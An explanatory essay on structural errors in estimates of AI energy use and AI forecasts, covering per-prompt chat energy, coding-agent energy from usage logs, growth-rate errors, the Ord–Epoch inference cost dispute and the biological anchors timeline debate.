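- **Chip time.** An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 10% utilisation, the answer takes one second of chip time.
- **Energy.** With its share of the server and the building, an H100 draws up to 1,500 watts. At 70% of that, one second takes 1,050 watt-seconds, or 0.3 Wh.

The table shows where the tenfold drop came from. The 2023 utilisation is what SemiAnalysis' figures imply if only output tokens are counted.

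| Assumption | Behind the 2.9 Wh | Behind the 0.3 Wh | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 500 | 4-fold |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75-fold |
| Rated FLOP per watt-second | 0.38 trillion (A100) | 0.66 trillion (H100) | 1.7-fold |
| Share of peak power drawn | 100% | 70% | 1.4-fold |
| Utilisation | 17% | 10% | 0.6-fold (an increase) |
| All together | | | 10-fold |

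The assumed number of tokens matters most, and it was probably wrong from the start, since Epoch AI cites a large set of chats in which the average answer had fewer than 300 tokens. Correcting only that input would have given an estimate of about 0.7 Wh in 2023. The assumptions about the chip and the model were reasonable when SemiAnalysis made them but later went out of date.

In August 2025, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues followed with *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which used the measured power draw of the machines serving Google's Gemini assistant. They report that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory around them 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh.

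Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o was within 25% of a measurement for a different company's models. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, includes five for typical chat services that lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

It would still be a mistake to multiply 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts to get Google's total, because a total requires the mean and 0.24 Wh is a median. Elsworth and colleagues rank Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the middle prompt, and report that model's average. They chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so the mean is probably higher.

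Google also reports that the median energy per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, makes the same inference and gets 9 Wh. The old figure of 3 Wh would then have been too low for Gemini at the time. Google attributes most of the fall, a factor of 23, to better models. But because of how Google defines the median, it would also drop suddenly if the middle prompt moved from a large model to a small one, even if neither model had become more efficient.

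*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This is higher than earlier figures, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which they leave out, so it doesn't show that answering now takes more energy. In October 2026, Bahi put a short chat answer at 0.34 Wh, excluding development energy.

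### What an agent does with one prompt

In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who works at the payments company Stripe, examined eight weeks of his own logs from Anthropic's coding agent. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and calls the model again at each one. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that they used 170 kilowatt-hours of electricity, with a range of 70 to 330, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt. Multiplying the number of prompts by the per-prompt rate for chat would have given 0.3 kilowatt-hours, nearly 600 times less.

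The structural error is using prompts as the unit, not the rate for chat. Hausfather compares measuring use by prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips.

Estimates per session aren't much better. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 41 Wh for a median session with the same agent, against Hausfather's 600 Wh. Most of the gap comes from session length, since Hausfather's sessions used about ten million tokens and Couch's about 592,000. Per million tokens, Hausfather's estimate is 60 Wh and Couch's is 69 Wh. Energy use also depends on the model. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a small model on a consumer device and measured only 3 Wh for a failed coding task, which can take 50 to 60 calls.

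Counting tokens can introduce the opposite error, because agents mostly reread stored text. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data on GitHub's coding agent, whose median request has 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them from storage, and 247 tokens of output. Earlier energy formulas have no term for stored input. Couch's rates, derived from Epoch AI's estimate for very long queries and Anthropic's price ratios, are 390 Wh per million tokens for new input, 39 for stored input and 1,950 for output. At these rates, the request would take 27 Wh if all the input counted as new, but it takes 4.9 Wh when the stored part is counted at its own rate.

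Nobody outside the AI companies knows the rate for stored input. Hausfather uses a range of 1% to 25% of the rate for new input, which gives 2.7 to 8.6 Wh for the same request. Once the formula has a term for stored input, the structural error becomes an uncertain number, which a range can cover. The logs may also have gaps. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) warns that when an agent delegates work to other agents, its own logs may not include all of their model calls.

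Bahi's reference values show how much the task matters:

| Task | Wh | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One task given to an agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The last two rows come entirely from the logs of two heavy users, Hausfather and Couch. Even so, if someone asks a chatbot twenty short questions and gives an agent one task, the agent's task uses over 95% of the electricity.

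### Errors in growth rates

A forecast that starts at double the true level stays at double if its growth rate is right, but the effect of a wrong growth rate compounds every year.

| Years ahead | Growth of 3 times a year | Growth of 4 times a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 1,050,000 | 18 |

An analyst with a year or two of data can easily confuse growth of 3x per year with growth of 4x. After five years, that mistake causes a larger error than being wrong about today's level by a factor of 4.

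Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how fast the supply of AI output tokens and the demand for them are growing. It estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could have produced up to 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025 with a large open model, and that demand was at most 4 billion. Supply grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly 10-fold. From those upper estimates, demand would catch up with supply in about 18 months, or in more than four years if it grew only fivefold a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison also has a structural problem, because the demand figures mix tokens from small and large models while the supply figures are for one large model.

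Forecasters of computing's electricity use have made this mistake before. McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* recounts that in 1999 the US coal industry claimed information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres used 4.4% in 2023. Even if all other computing equipment used the same amount, the claim was nearly six times too high. Overestimating growth by 9% a year for 21 years is enough to produce an error that large.

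### What Ord and Epoch AI hold fixed

Two people can agree on every number and still reach opposite conclusions about a trend if they hold different things fixed. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the cost of using AI will remain a heavy burden. He says reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A company has to pay for those outputs each time someone uses the model, but it can spread training costs over all users.

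Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, one OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million in December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

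Ord's data came from models that were the best available at their release, so Ord tracked the cost of the newest abilities, while Epoch AI tracked the cost of an old one. Suppose the hardest task AI can do always costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible, and the cost of that task then falls by 90% each year. A company that repeats the same task pays $50,000, then $5,000, then $500, while one that always moves on to the newest task pays $50,000 every year.

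Epoch AI is right that Ord's data can't show that any particular task will stay expensive. But Ord's conclusion holds for a company that has to match its rivals' newest abilities, and Epoch AI accepts that the initial costs can be significant. It also concedes that costs may fall more slowly for real work than it estimates, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

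Ord's other claim, that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute for running the model, is much less certain. Ord estimated this from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its compute axes. A hundredfold increase in compute for running the model raised a test score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the larger gain would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times more compute. The ratio between the two gains determines the exponent in this calculation, so a small misreading of the chart can change the result tenfold. If the true ratio were two-thirds instead of half, the answer would be 1,000 times.

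### The biological anchors dispute

The best-known argument over structural error in AI forecasting concerns a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report estimated when "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would become affordable. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes, Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does as much, and adjusted for improving algorithms. Cotra then compared the result with the growth of affordable compute to get a date.

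Nobody knew the training requirement, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, or "anchors". Some depended on whether the AI had to plan over seconds or years. The most extreme counted all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The resulting median date was in the early 2050s.

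Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the framework itself was wrong. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. If he is right, widening the ranges wouldn't help, because averaging guesses that are unrelated to how people will build AI only produces another unrelated guess. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives the evolution anchor as an example. Over 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, a type of worm, and we can learn little about how humans evolved from the number of calculations in worms.

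Shortly before Yudkowsky published this objection, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky had cautioned on his blog Cold Takes that the report was not "pinpointing" the most likely year, since a breakthrough in algorithms could bring transformative AI much sooner. On this view the report sets a latest date, because if even a very wasteful method becomes affordable by then, a better method can only bring the date forward.

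That is a good defence of a latest plausible date, but not of a median. A latest date is only a bound, like a compute floor, so it can't support the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive around then. It also gives no reason to think an early date is unlikely, yet Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that the main problem with Cotra's model was an input. Cotra expected "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the predicted 1.3-fold. Cotra had based that estimate mainly on one study of image recognition and had said that this was the part of the model she had spent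 the least time on.

Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6 times a year, but 12 years at 10.7 times a year. Making an anchor ten times larger adds just one or two years, so critics who attacked the strangest anchors were mostly attacking the less important input. When the analyst John Crox put updated growth figures into a later version of the model, its date moved to 2030.

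*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that progress also sped up because developers found that models do better when they spend more compute on each answer, something Cotra's model didn't measure. A commenter there objects that this gain is limited because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late and that its wide ranges gave false reassurance. But the new approach he expected hasn't replaced deep learning, and a wrong growth rate explains most of the error. That doesn't prove the formula right. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but this is much weaker evidence for the formula than correctly predicting an event would be.

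### How to find structural errors

**An independent second method can check an estimate.** Couch's typical day of coding used about 1,300 Wh and $17.50 worth of tokens, or roughly 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, about $10 billion, would imply 85 megawatts. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that serving took more than 8% of Anthropic's capacity of over a gigawatt, or more than 80 megawatts.

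The match is less reassuring than it looks because 80 megawatts is only a lower bound. Serving made up about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If serving also took 40% of a gigawatt, it drew 400 megawatts, nearly five times Couch's figure. Couch mentions one possible reason for the gap, that subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than the price list implies.

Methods also need independent assumptions. Hausfather ran the same token counts through three published methods, but Anthropic's prices influenced the rate for stored input in all three, so their agreement can't show whether price is a good guide to energy.

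A formula can be tested on a case where the answer is known. For its estimate of global supply, Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 real runs of an open model. The predictions fitted the runs best with chips achieving 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the predicted output of a 72-chip rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

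A formula can fit known results well and still leave something out, though. The 30% bandwidth figure is so low partly because the model has no separate term for communication between chips, so the figure includes that delay too. The same correction would be wrong for chips with faster connections. A known case also tests only the part of a calculation that it covers. Couch's token counts reproduced a month's bill of about $480 to within a dollar, which shows that the counts were right but doesn't test the energy per token.

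**The analyst can check for omitted energy use** by following a request through the system and listing everything that uses power because of it. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, 127 count the AI chips and 112 the rest of the server, but only one fully counts idle machines. Google's measurement suggests that idle machines add about a tenth, so that omission is small.

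Comparing the estimate with a known total can reveal larger errors. By Ostrovsky's account, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026. A billion chat answers a day, at 0.34 Wh each, draw 14 megawatts. Even ten billion would draw only 140 megawatts, less than 1% of the total. Nearly all of AI's electricity must therefore go to other uses, such as agents, video, training and experiments, which an error bar on the energy of a chat answer would not include.
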